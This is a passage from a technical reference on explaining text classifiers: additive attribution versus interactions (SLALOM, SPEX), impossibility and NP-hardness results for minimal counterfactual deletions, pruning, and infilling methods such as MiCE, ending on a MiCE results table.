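Leemann and colleagues created data in which the sum of the contributions of a text's words determined the probability of a positive label. Each text was a random string of words, 15 on average, drawn from a list of ten. "Perfect" contributed 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6, while "worst", "bad" and "ok" contributed −1.5, −1.0 and −0.6. The other four, such as "movie", contributed nothing. The researchers trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data. All three had their usual positional embeddings, and the two BERT models had their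 special token.

In tests on "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on, the correct score rose by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' scores were almost constant, and adding layers did not change this. Ordinary fully connected networks, which have no attention, learned the rule with only modest errors. Each "perfect" should have received a SHAP value of 1.5 at every length. As one would expect from almost constant scores, the values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

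Scores from a four-layer BERT show how this happens:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

Even a sum with different weights for each position cannot match these scores. The first two rows mean that "perfect" adds nothing in second position, so "worst perfect" would score the same as "worst", which is −2.6. The actual score is 0.0, close to the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

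Texts made up of a single repeated word were very rare in the training data, so part of the failure could be poor extrapolation. Leemann and colleagues also compared models on 10,000 fresh texts of the normal kind. They fitted a plain sum to each transformer's scores, and then a model of their own called SLALOM, which is based on averages. The table gives the mean squared error of each fit:

| Transformer | Plain sum | SLALOM |
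|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, 1 layer | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, 12 layers | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

SLALOM fits better than the sum every time, though for GPT-2 the difference is small. An error of 0.26 means the sum is typically off by about 0.5, while the true scores in this data have a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the transformers' scores vary about as much, a sum describes them fairly well on normal texts but badly on unusual ones.

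### Two numbers per word

SLALOM stands for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$, which is the score the token would get alone, and an importance $s(t)$, which determines how much it counts next to other tokens. The score of a text is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}.$$

For example, suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of −3, while "awful" has a value of −2 and an importance of 2. In the text "the awful", "the" gets a weight of $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{2}) \approx 0.007$ and "awful" gets about 0.993. The score is

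$$0.007 \times 1 + 0.993 \times (-2) \approx -1.98.$$

Adding the two values would give −1. Alone, "the" looks mildly positive, but next to "awful" it barely affects the score. When Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM to a real film review, "the" similarly had a positive value and very low importance.

Adding the same number to every token's importance leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences in importance matter. This makes the model easy to recover from black-box access, at least if the classifier follows it. Running "the" and "awful" separately gives their values, 1 and −2. Running them together gives −1.98, which implies that "the" has a weight of about 0.007 and that the two importances differ by 5. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $2V - 1$ runs are enough. This minimal method is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to thousands of runs instead.

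The two numbers can help find weaknesses in a classifier. In a case study on a BERT model trained on film reviews, Leemann and colleagues looked for tokens with high importance and strongly negative values. They found several that aren't criticisms, including "anyway", "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". They changed a review's label from positive to negative with four small edits, such as adding some of these words, that left its content essentially the same.

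However, SLALOM can express only some of the patterns that a sum cannot. It can express redundancy: if two slurs both have a value of 3 and a high importance, deleting one barely changes the score. But SLALOM's score is a weighted average of token values, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, and two tokens that are negative alone can never be positive together. If "not" scores −0.5 alone and "bad" scores −2, "not bad" must score between −2 and −0.5. SLALOM also cannot express a conjunction in which two words each score 0 alone but have a nonzero score together.

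Averaging is only one reason that transformer scores are not sums of word contributions. The feed-forward networks and later layers do more than average, which is why transformers can handle phrases such as "not bad". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

### Does a sum work near one text?

A defender of LIME or SHAP could accept all of this and reply that an attribution explains only one decision. On this view, its weights have to be accurate only for texts close to the original, not for every text, and even a very curved function is nearly linear over a small enough region.

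That reply is weaker for text than for numbers. A loan applicant's income can change by a pound, but the smallest deletion from a text is a whole token, and a counterfactual may need several. The reply is still fair, and Leemann and colleagues tested it. They deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict how much the score would change. A version of SLALOM fitted to deletions from the same text had up to 70% less error than the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network and divides it among the tokens. LIME and SHAP did no better. So a sum can be noticeably wrong even within ten deletions of the original.

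Yet a method can be bad at predicting the size of a change and still put the words in a useful order. In the standard deletion test, researchers remove the highest-ranked tokens first and measure how far the score falls. In the insertion test, they add the highest-ranked tokens first and measure how quickly the score recovers. These are the averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with the better-scoring version of SLALOM in each row:

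| Test | SLALOM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Film reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Restaurant reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.801 | 0.854 |
| Restaurant reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.018 |

On film reviews the two perform almost the same. On restaurant reviews SHAP does better at deletion, and the version of SLALOM built to predict changes accurately scores 0.687, the worst of the SLALOM versions. This is probably because the deletion test only requires ranking the words in the right order. If the real effects of three words are 2, 1 and 0.5, an explanation that gives them 6, 3 and 1.5 ranks them perfectly even though its predictions are far off.

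These are averages over many reviews, and most reviews have a few strongly opinionated words that any sensible method will find. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for the set of words or sentences whose removal would change a model's output the most. Sets chosen by accounting for interactions changed the output over 20% more than sets chosen from an additive fit. Additive rankings are therefore usable, but they miss the effects of interactions.

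### How much interaction there is

Kang and colleagues measured how far real models are from additive. Their approach starts from the fact that any score over all the ways of masking a text has an exact formula of the form

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

where $S$ is the set of masked words and the sum includes one term for every possible set of words $T$. Each term changes sign whenever one more of its words is masked. An additive score needs only the constant and the terms for single words. Any term for two or more words is an interaction.

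A text with 20 different positions has over a million terms, and the number doubles with each extra position. For this reason, AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) calls exhaustive analysis computationally infeasible. But if only a few terms are large, they don't all need to be checked. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Here the "message" is the list of words in a large term. For a text with 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five words, out of many millions of possible combinations.

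The experiment used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 20 film reviews in each length group. The measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Words in review | Best additive fit | Additive plus pairs | SPEX | Terms SPEX used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 209 |
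| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | not feasible | 0.87 | 118 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | not feasible | 0.76 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 | 82 |

For short reviews, a sum of word contributions explains most of the variation in the score, and adding terms for pairs of words explains most of the rest. For long reviews, a sum leaves about 40% unexplained. SPEX used fewer terms on long reviews but also fit them worse, so it probably missed more interactions there, and the lower count does not show that long reviews have fewer.

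SHAP did much worse than the best additive fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.62 on the shortest reviews, −0.25 on those with 32 to 63 words and −17.31 on the longest. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because SHAP values are meant to add up to the classifier's score for the complete text, while the test randomly hid about half the words. The whole table calls for the same caution, because it measures how additive the classifier is over all possible deletions, most of which are far from the original text.

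Sentiment is also an easy case, since most opinion words in a review express the same sentiment. Kang and colleagues ran a similar test on a small Llama language model from Meta, which had to answer questions by combining facts from several sentences. They masked whole sentences and measured how likely the model still was to give its original answer. With 8 to 15 sentences, the best additive fit reached only 0.38. Adding pairs raised this to 0.63, and adding groups of up to four raised it to 0.84. This is another case of conjunction, because when an answer needs two facts, masking either one can be enough to lose it.

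Some interactions involve more than two words. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", formed a four-word interaction that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This fits the idea that the model recognised the familiar puzzle and missed the change.

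A Llama model got the same question right only 11.8% of the time. The prompt ended with an irrelevant remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever. SPEX gave many words in that sentence a negative effect, although the remark is, if anything, a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence, a direct check on this result, raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%.

ProxySPEX gets similar results with about a tenth of the runs. It masks words at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output, and reads the interactions off the trees. On a review of several hundred words, about 200 terms described a sentiment classifier's behaviour nearly as well as the full set of trees did. Butler and colleagues also found that when a set of words has one of the largest terms, the smaller sets made by dropping one word usually do too (more than 80% of them, on average).

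Starting with single words does not always find the important combinations. In this formula, even purely redundant words have large single-word terms, because each term reflects a word's average effect over all the ways of masking the others. If either of two words is enough for a block, each one matters whenever the other is masked. But deleting only one of them from the complete text does not lift the block, because the other is still present.

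*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares the interactions in 15 models, including BERT and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The interactions that two models share tend to involve only a few tokens, as in "not bad", while those found in just one of them more often involve many.

### What attributions cannot tell

An attribution can also mislead someone who reads it correctly as a summary of the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score over a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum with no interactions between features, each feature gets the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds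 up the model's slope along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that, for reasonably flexible models, attributions such as SHAP values can be no better than random guessing for working out what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and it scores an applicant at 5 and other people at 3 on average. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between those scores, so income gets an attribution of 2. It would get 2 whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, lower it or leave it the same. The attribution depends on how the model scores people with quite different incomes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a small change in this applicant's income.

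A feature with an attribution of zero can still change the output, but people sometimes conclude that it has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the values that SHAP estimates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any rule for reading the attributions will fail on some models, but not necessarily on all of them. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that errors are also common in the average case, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image data sets.

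The result does not transfer directly to deleted words, because its proof assumes features that vary continuously. The proof would extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a word is only present or absent. For deletions, the closest equivalent is Fernández-Loría and colleagues' pair of filters, which have identical SHAP values even though one requires deleting both words to change its decision and the other requires deleting only one.

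Bilodeau and colleagues need fairly complex models for their result, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that additive attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features can't. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), which studies eight Gemma 3 models, points to a related problem with adding attributions. If one word has an attribution of 3 and another has −3, they cancel, and the pair looks unimportant even if the two words have a large effect together.

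Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then running it many times to find out. They found that this approach can beat more complicated attribution methods.

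## Finding the smallest change without additivity

When words interact, a search that follows the score can miss the smallest explanation. Suppose a filter gives a text a score of 0.9 and flags anything that scores 0.5 or more. Only five of the words affect the score. Deleting *a* or *b* alone changes nothing, because either word can stand in for the other, but deleting both lowers the score by 0.7. Deleting any one, two or three of the words *c*, *d* and *e* lowers the score by 0.05, 0.20 or 0.45 respectively. The total drop is the sum of the drops from the two groups.

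SEDC, the best-first search for words to delete, would go like this:

| Round | Words deleted | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* (or *b*) | 0.90 | yes |
| 1 | *c* (or *d*, or *e*) | 0.85 | yes |
| 2 | *c* and *a* (or *b*) | 0.85 | yes |
| 2 | *c* and *d* (or *e*) | 0.70 | yes |
| 3 | *c*, *d* and *a* (or *b*) | 0.70 | yes |
| 3 | *c*, *d* and *e* | 0.45 | no |

The search follows the small early drops and returns {*c*, *d*, *e*} without ever trying {*a*, *b*}, which would have lowered the score to 0.20. Trimming can't shorten {*c*, *d*, *e*}, because it is irreducible. Letting the search run longer doesn't help much either, because SEDC always expands the partial set with the lowest score. {*a*} and {*b*} have the highest scores, so it expands them last. Before that, it records sets such as {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, which flips the decision but contains two unnecessary words.

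Ranking by SHAP values works better here. The values are 0.35 each for *a* and *b* and 0.15 each for the other three, so SHAP-C deletes *a* and *b* first and finds the smallest explanation at once. Ramon and colleagues likewise recommend the similar LIME-C over SEDC because its results were steadier. But with other scores, SHAP-C can make unnecessary deletions. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example, C has the largest SHAP value but never affects the decision, so SHAP-C would delete C needlessly before deleting A and B.

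### A filter with a list of word pairs

There is probably no better ranking that works for every classifier, and a simple filter shows why. The filter has a list of word pairs and flags any text that contains both words of a pair. Suppose the list is free–prize, free–click, free–winner, prize–claim, click–link and winner–cash, and a message contains all seven words. To get the message through, its writer has to delete at least one word from every pair.

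If each word is a dot and each pair is a line between two dots, the task is to find the fewest dots that touch every line, called a minimum vertex cover. Deleting "prize", "click" and "winner" breaks all six pairs. The obvious strategy of starting with "free", which is in three pairs, takes four deletions because the other three pairs have no words in common. Some four-word answers, such as {free, claim, link, cash}, are even irreducible.

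Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time). P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method, and NP is the class of those for which an efficient check can confirm a "yes", given the right evidence. The question "Can three deletions get this message through?" is in NP because one run of the filter can check any three words someone proposes deleting. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Vertex cover is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, in which case no efficient method solves every vertex cover problem.

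Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply this theory to classifiers with yes-or-no features. They ask whether changing at most $k$ features can change the label. This problem is solvable in polynomial time for a perceptron, which has no hidden layers and therefore an additive score, but is NP-complete for a multilayer network.

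The method for perceptrons is nearly the same as the one that makes SEDC's first answer a smallest one, but it can also add features. Suppose three words have weights of 3, −5 and −2, and a flagged text contains the first and third. Removing the first word lowers the score by 3, adding the second lowers it by 5, and removing the third raises it by 2. So the best single change is to add the second word, and the best pair is to add the second and remove the first. If the best $k$ changes do not flip the label, no other $k$ changes will.

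For multilayer networks, Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any vertex cover problem into a network whose smallest change is the smallest cover. The pair filter shows how little machinery this takes. Let $x_u$ be 1 if word $u$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Then

$$\max(0,\ x_u + x_v - 1)$$

is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. This is a standard network unit, called a ReLU. One hidden layer with a unit for each pair, followed by a sum and a threshold of 1, is the whole filter. The hardness results also extend to transformers, as Bassan and colleagues point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, because transformers can express at least as much as these simple networks.

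Finding the smallest change may be even harder in deeper networks. Under a further unproven assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have a limited number of digits.

### Settling for nearly the smallest

When the smallest explanation is too hard to find, a method that always comes close would be nearly as good. One such method for the pair filter is to find a pair whose words are both still in the text, delete both, and repeat until no such pair remains. The chosen pairs share no words, and any explanation must delete at least one word from each, so this method deletes at most twice as many words as necessary. In the example, it could delete six words instead of three.

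No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding the smallest change for every neural network, unless P = NP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) studies the smallest set of features that preserves the label when fixed values, such as a mask token, replace all the others. It proves that finding this set is NP-complete, and that for any $\epsilon > 0$ it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of features. For a 200-word text and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that factor is about 190, only slightly better than the factor of 200 guaranteed by keeping every word. The same limit applies to deletions, because for any network one can build a second one in which deleting a set of words flips the label exactly when keeping only that set preserves the label in the first.

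Artelt and colleagues study Wachter and colleagues' penalised problem, which has a squared penalty for missing the target score. They show that for every polynomial $p$, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best for networks with one hidden layer and $n$ nodes. This factor applies to the penalised objective, not to the number of words changed.

The proof starts from a logical formula and builds a network whose output is 0 if the input satisfies the formula and at least $M$ if it does not. The target is 0. Missing it adds a penalty of at least $M^2$, and $M is so large that this exceeds the penalty for any possible change, even multiplied by the approximation factor $2^{p(n)}$. An approximate answer therefore has to hit the target exactly, which requires finding an input that satisfies the formula, an NP-hard problem. So in these networks it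 is hard to find any valid counterfactual, not just the smallest one.

Deleting all of a flagged text is usually a valid counterfactual, so for deletions the result of Artelt and colleagues matters less than the limits on length. They also cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that no efficient method can always find a change within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest one for a network with $n$ neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

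### Pruning

An irreducible explanation seems a more modest goal, and the usual way to get one is pruning. Pruning starts with any set of words whose deletion flips the decision, and puts them back one at a time. A restored word stays if the text still passes the filter, and is removed again if the filter flags the text. For a set of ten words, one pass takes 10 runs, whereas testing every smaller selection takes 1,022.

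Pruning works if the filter is monotone, meaning that deleting more words never brings the flag back. If putting one word back restores the flag, then putting back other words along with it must restore the flag too. So after one pass, deleting only part of the remaining set can't remove the flag. The pair filter and the filter in the first example are both monotone.

The result depends on the order in which pruning tests the words, though. Suppose it starts with all five words deleted in the first example. If it tests *a* and *b* first, it restores both and ends with {*c*, *d*, *e*} deleted. If it tests *c*, *d* and *e* first, it ends with {*a*, *b*} deleted.

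Classifiers that handle language well are not monotone. Masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" changed a sentiment classifier's label to negative, but masking "fails" as well would probably change it back to positive. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. For an input whose first feature is 0 and second is 1, replacing only the second with a random value changes the label half the time. Replacing both changes it only a quarter of the time, because the first may become 1 and keep the label at 1.

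Without monotonicity, pruning can get stuck. Suppose a text scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and three words *p*, *q* and *r* have these effects:

| Words deleted | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.4 | no |
| *q* (or *r*) | 0.9 | yes |
| *p* and *q* (or *r*) | 0.6 | yes |
| *q* and *r* | 0.8 | yes |
| *p*, *q* and *r* | 0.3 | no |

With all three words deleted, the flag returns if any one of them is put back. Pruning therefore stops there, although deleting *p* alone is enough. Pruning can guarantee only that no single deleted word can be put back without the flag returning. Even that may take several passes, because putting back one word can make it possible to put back another that failed earlier.

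Bassan and colleagues prove that finding even an irreducible set is NP-hard for a neural network with a single fixed replacement value, as in masking. One of their constructions, adapted to deletions, uses a filter that lets a text through only if every word is deleted or the pattern of deletions solves a certain logical formula. Deleting everything always works, but it is irreducible only if no smaller deletion solves the formula. A method that always returned an irreducible set would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

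Real classifiers do not contain logical puzzles of this kind, so pruning may rarely get stuck. Vermeire and Martens found that nearly all the explanations of cat pictures they could check were irreducible without any pruning.

### Short texts

All these results are about the worst case. They show that no efficient method succeeds on every network and every input, but a particular filter and a particular prompt may be easy. Many prompts are also short enough to try every small deletion. The table gives the number of queries this takes:

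| Words in the text | Up to 2 deletions | Up to 3 deletions | Up to 4 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | 251,175 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 1,333,500 | 66,018,450 |

At 100 queries a second, testing every combination of up to three word deletions takes about three and a half minutes for a 50-word prompt and 3.7 hours for a 200-word prompt. Allowing a fourth deletion in the 200-word prompt increases the time to more than a week. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only for short prompts with short explanations.

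If an exhaustive search finds no explanation of up to three words, every explanation has at least four. If SEDC has found one with five, the smallest has either four or five. Another option is to delete whole sentences instead of words. A 200-word text with ten sentences has only 1,023 possible combinations of sentences to delete, but the explanation is coarser.

Knowing something about the filter can reduce the number of queries far more. Suppose it flags a text only when both words of some pair are present, and the text needs at most three deletions. The smallest change can then be found without trying all 1.3 million combinations. The search first finds one complete pair by deleting other words for as long as the text stays flagged, which takes at most 200 queries. At least one word of that pair has to go, so the search tries deleting each in turn from the original text and repeats the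 process on the words that remain. With up to three deletions, this takes at most seven searches for a pair, or about 1,400 queries. Barceló and colleagues mention vertex cover as an example of a problem that is NP-complete yet quick to solve when the answer is small.

Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to accept a counterfactual with good enough properties instead of looking for the best one, since heuristic methods often produce useful explanations. They also want more research on average cases. Bassan and colleagues agree that their limits do not apply directly to the running time of heuristics, but add that many heuristics for finding sufficient sets scale badly anyway. An explanation with one word too many is usually good enough for someone whose message a filter has blocked. The extra word matters more to a regulator or developer who wants to know the smallest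 change that would alter the decision.

### Decisions that add up when scores do not

A non-additive score does not make the search hard if the decision still depends only on comparing some sum with a threshold. The logistic function of a sum is a familiar example. A less obvious one is the softmax-weighted average, which SLALOM uses to approximate transformers. The derivation that follows is original to this reference.

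Let word $i$ have importance $s_i$ and value $v_i$, and suppose the filter flags a text if its score is at least $T$:

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} \geq T.$$

The denominator is always positive, so multiplying both sides by it does not change which texts the filter flags. Moving everything to the left then gives

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i - T) \geq 0.$$

Each word now has a fixed term, $e^{s_i}(v_i - T)$, and deleting the word removes that term without affecting the others. The decision is therefore additive, although the score is not. Deleting words in descending order of this term until the remaining sum falls below 0 gives a smallest deletion. At least one word has to remain, because an average over no words is undefined. If no word has a value below $T$, no deletion can flip the decision.

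For example, take a threshold of 1 and a text with five words:

| Word | $e^{s}$ | $v$ | $e^{s}(v - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| offer | 12 | 1.5 | 6 |
| deal | 12 | 1.5 | 6 |
| jackpot | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| lottery | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| meeting | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The terms add up to 11, so the filter flags the text, which scores 46/35, or about 1.31. Deleting "offer" and "deal" subtracts 12 from the sum and lowers the score to 0.91, which flips the decision. No single word has a term above 11, so two deletions are the minimum.

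SEDC misses this explanation. Deleting "jackpot" alone brings the score to 1.206, slightly lower than the 1.217 from deleting "offer", so SEDC starts with "jackpot". Its best next step is to delete "offer" as well, which brings the score to 1.045, and it then needs to delete a third word. The score is misleading because deleting a heavily weighted word also gives the remaining words more weight, which can hide part of the deletion's effect.

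This ranking depends on the threshold, unlike the ranking for an additive score. At a threshold of 1.25, the term for "offer" is 3 and the term for "jackpot" is 3.75, so their order reverses. Adding the same number to every importance does not change the ranking, because it multiplies every term by the same positive factor.

The result is exact for a single attention step if each word's importance and value are fixed and the classifier's score is a linear function of the average. Deep networks only approximate this, because their feed-forward networks and later layers do more than take averages, so a word's value can depend on its neighbours. Deleting a word also shifts the positions of the words after it. For a real network, the ranking is a way to choose which deletions to try first, and each proposed explanation must still be checked with the classifier.

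Some simple decisions cannot be made by comparing a sum of per-word terms with a threshold $T$. Suppose a filter flags the pairs *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* but no other combination of two of these words. If it used such a sum, the terms for *a* and *b* would have to total at least $T$, as would those for *c* and *d*, so all four would total at least $2T$. But the terms for *a* and *c* would have to total less than $T$, as would those for *b* and *d*, so all four would also total less than $2T$. (A constant in the sum only shifts $T$.) This contradiction rules out the shortcut for any filter that treats two pairs of words this way.

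### Many answers to "why"

The first example has two irreducible counterfactuals, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*, *e*}. Its six minimal sufficient reasons each contain one word from each set, such as {*a*, *c*}. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) match the two kinds of explanation to different questions. A sufficient reason answers "Why did the filter flag this text?", and a counterfactual answers "Why did it not let the text through?" All six reasons and both counterfactuals are correct answers to their questions.

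Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that a single decision on $n$ features can have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimal sufficient reasons. Counterfactuals can be just as numerous, even for an additive score. Suppose a filter counts suspicious words and flags any text with at least 11. If a text has 21, deleting any 11 of them flips the decision and deleting fewer does not, so there are 352,716 smallest counterfactuals.

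Models other than deep networks can therefore have many explanations too. But an additive score ranks the words, and the highest-ranked words form a smallest explanation. When words interact, such a ranking may not exist. The sets {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*, *e*} have no word in common, and no fixed contribution per word can show which of the five matters most.

A counterfactual that deletes *a* and *b* shows only that the text would have passed the filter without them. Saying "The filter flagged your text because of *a* and *b*" claims more, because it suggests that the other words were harmless, when deleting *c*, *d* and *e* would also have worked. The explanation a person receives can depend on the search method or the order of pruning, and a company that knows of several can choose the one that makes its filter look most reasonable. Giving people more than one explanation, preferably with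 few words in common, would reduce this problem.

Bassan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one minimal set of features that a classifier relies on across all possible inputs. But this set includes every feature that affects the classifier's output on at least one input. For a text filter, that could be most of the vocabulary, so the set does little to explain why the filter flagged a particular message.

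The claim that a model made a particular decision because of a word is better supported when deleting that word alone flips the decision. Bassan and colleagues prove that such a word belongs to every sufficient reason for the decision, and checking for one takes a single run per word. Proving that a word played no part is much harder. It requires showing that the word belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, and for neural networks this problem is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, which researchers believe to be harder than NP. A company may therefore have no practical way to prove that a word was irrelevant.

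## Replacing words so that the text stays natural

Deleting a word from a bag of words leaves another ordinary bag of words, because nearly every entry was already zero, but deleting a word from a sentence can leave text that nobody would write. If "The plot makes no sense" loses its last word, a deep classifier has to label "The plot makes no", and training on complete sentences did little to determine how it should label such a fragment. If the label changes, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence.

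The explanation is still valid, since the classifier does give the shorter text a different label. But someone who hears that a review would have counted as positive without the word "sense" will probably assume that this also holds for normal reviews without that word, and the test doesn't support that. Masking has the same problem. A placeholder keeps the other words in position, but the training data usually contains only complete texts, so the placeholder is unfamiliar to the classifier too.

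### Confident answers to broken questions

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted as many words as they could without changing a model's answer, the opposite of looking for a small deletion that changes it. They ranked the words by how much deleting each one alone lowered the model's confidence, deleted the least important word, and repeated both steps for as long as the answer stayed the same.

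Feng and colleagues deleted words from texts while keeping the model's answer the same, and people mostly could not make sense of what was left. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the only word left in the question was "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions about a paragraph shrank to 2.3 words. People scored 81 out of 100 on the full questions and 32 on the shortened ones. For questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. When shown a shortened text next to one with random words deleted, people preferred each about half the time.

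In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave the practice locations of both teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed. The question no longer showed which team it was about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the models had never been trained to give low confidence on meaningless text. They then trained the models to give low confidence on the shortened texts, which helped somewhat. The average length of a shortened question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

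These models predate BERT, but the same problem occurs in other models, including image classifiers. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that some image classifiers stayed confident when 95% of the picture was masked and people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. They also found that border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures. So a model's answer to a fragment that people find meaningless may reflect a real pattern in its data.

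A search that deletes words may delete more than necessary, because a classifier can keep its label long after the evidence for it has gone. In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?* (2023), Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët found that SEDC's counterfactuals moved further from the original text as the classifiers became more complex. SEDC had to mask the last three words of "This is one of Polanski's best films" to change a DistilBERT classifier's label, while a method that could replace words only had to change "best" to "worst".

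### Taking evidence away and putting it in

Infilling replaces masked words with new ones. If deleting words flips a classifier's label, those words mattered to the decision, but if replacing them flips it, the new words alone may be responsible. Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and calls a review positive if the total is above 0. "Good" scores 2, "awful" scores −3, and all other words score 0. The review "The food was good and the room was quiet" scores 2. Replacing "quiet" with "awful" lowers the total to −1 and flips the label, even though deleting "quiet" would have left the score unchanged.

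Infilling can help explain why a filter let a harmless page through, which deletion rarely can. It can insert a phrase that would have triggered the filter, and a language model can narrow the many possible phrases to those that fit the page.

### MiCE

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) introduced the best-known infilling method, MiCE, in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*. It uses a predictor, which is the classifier to explain, and an editor, which is a language model that fills in blanks.

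The first stage trains the editor:

1. Take a text and measure how sensitive the predictor's score for its label is to each token, using the slope of the score with respect to the token's embedding.
2. Mask the most sensitive 20% to 55% of the tokens, with the exact share picked at random.
3. Put the text's label in front of it and train the editor to restore the missing words.

The editor learns which words tend to fill such gaps in a positive review and which in a negative one. The second stage uses this to change the label:

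1. Put the *other* label in front of the text, so that the editor fills the gaps with words typical of that label.
2. Mask a share of the most sensitive tokens, between 0% and 55%, and generate 15 versions.
3. Run the predictor on each version. If one has the new label, try masking less. If none does, try masking more. Do this for four different shares.
4. If no version has worked, keep the three most promising and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

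Step 3 is a binary search, which works best if masking more of the text never makes the label harder to flip. That isn't guaranteed here, especially since the editor's replacement words are partly random.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on predictors built from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They measured an edit's size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. To measure fluency, they hid each word in turn in the original and edited texts and compared how well the language model T5 could predict the hidden words. They expressed this comparison as a ratio, where 1 means the edited text is as predictable as the original.

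| | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 100% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Average size of edit | 17.3% | 26.1% | 33.1% |
| Fluency | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

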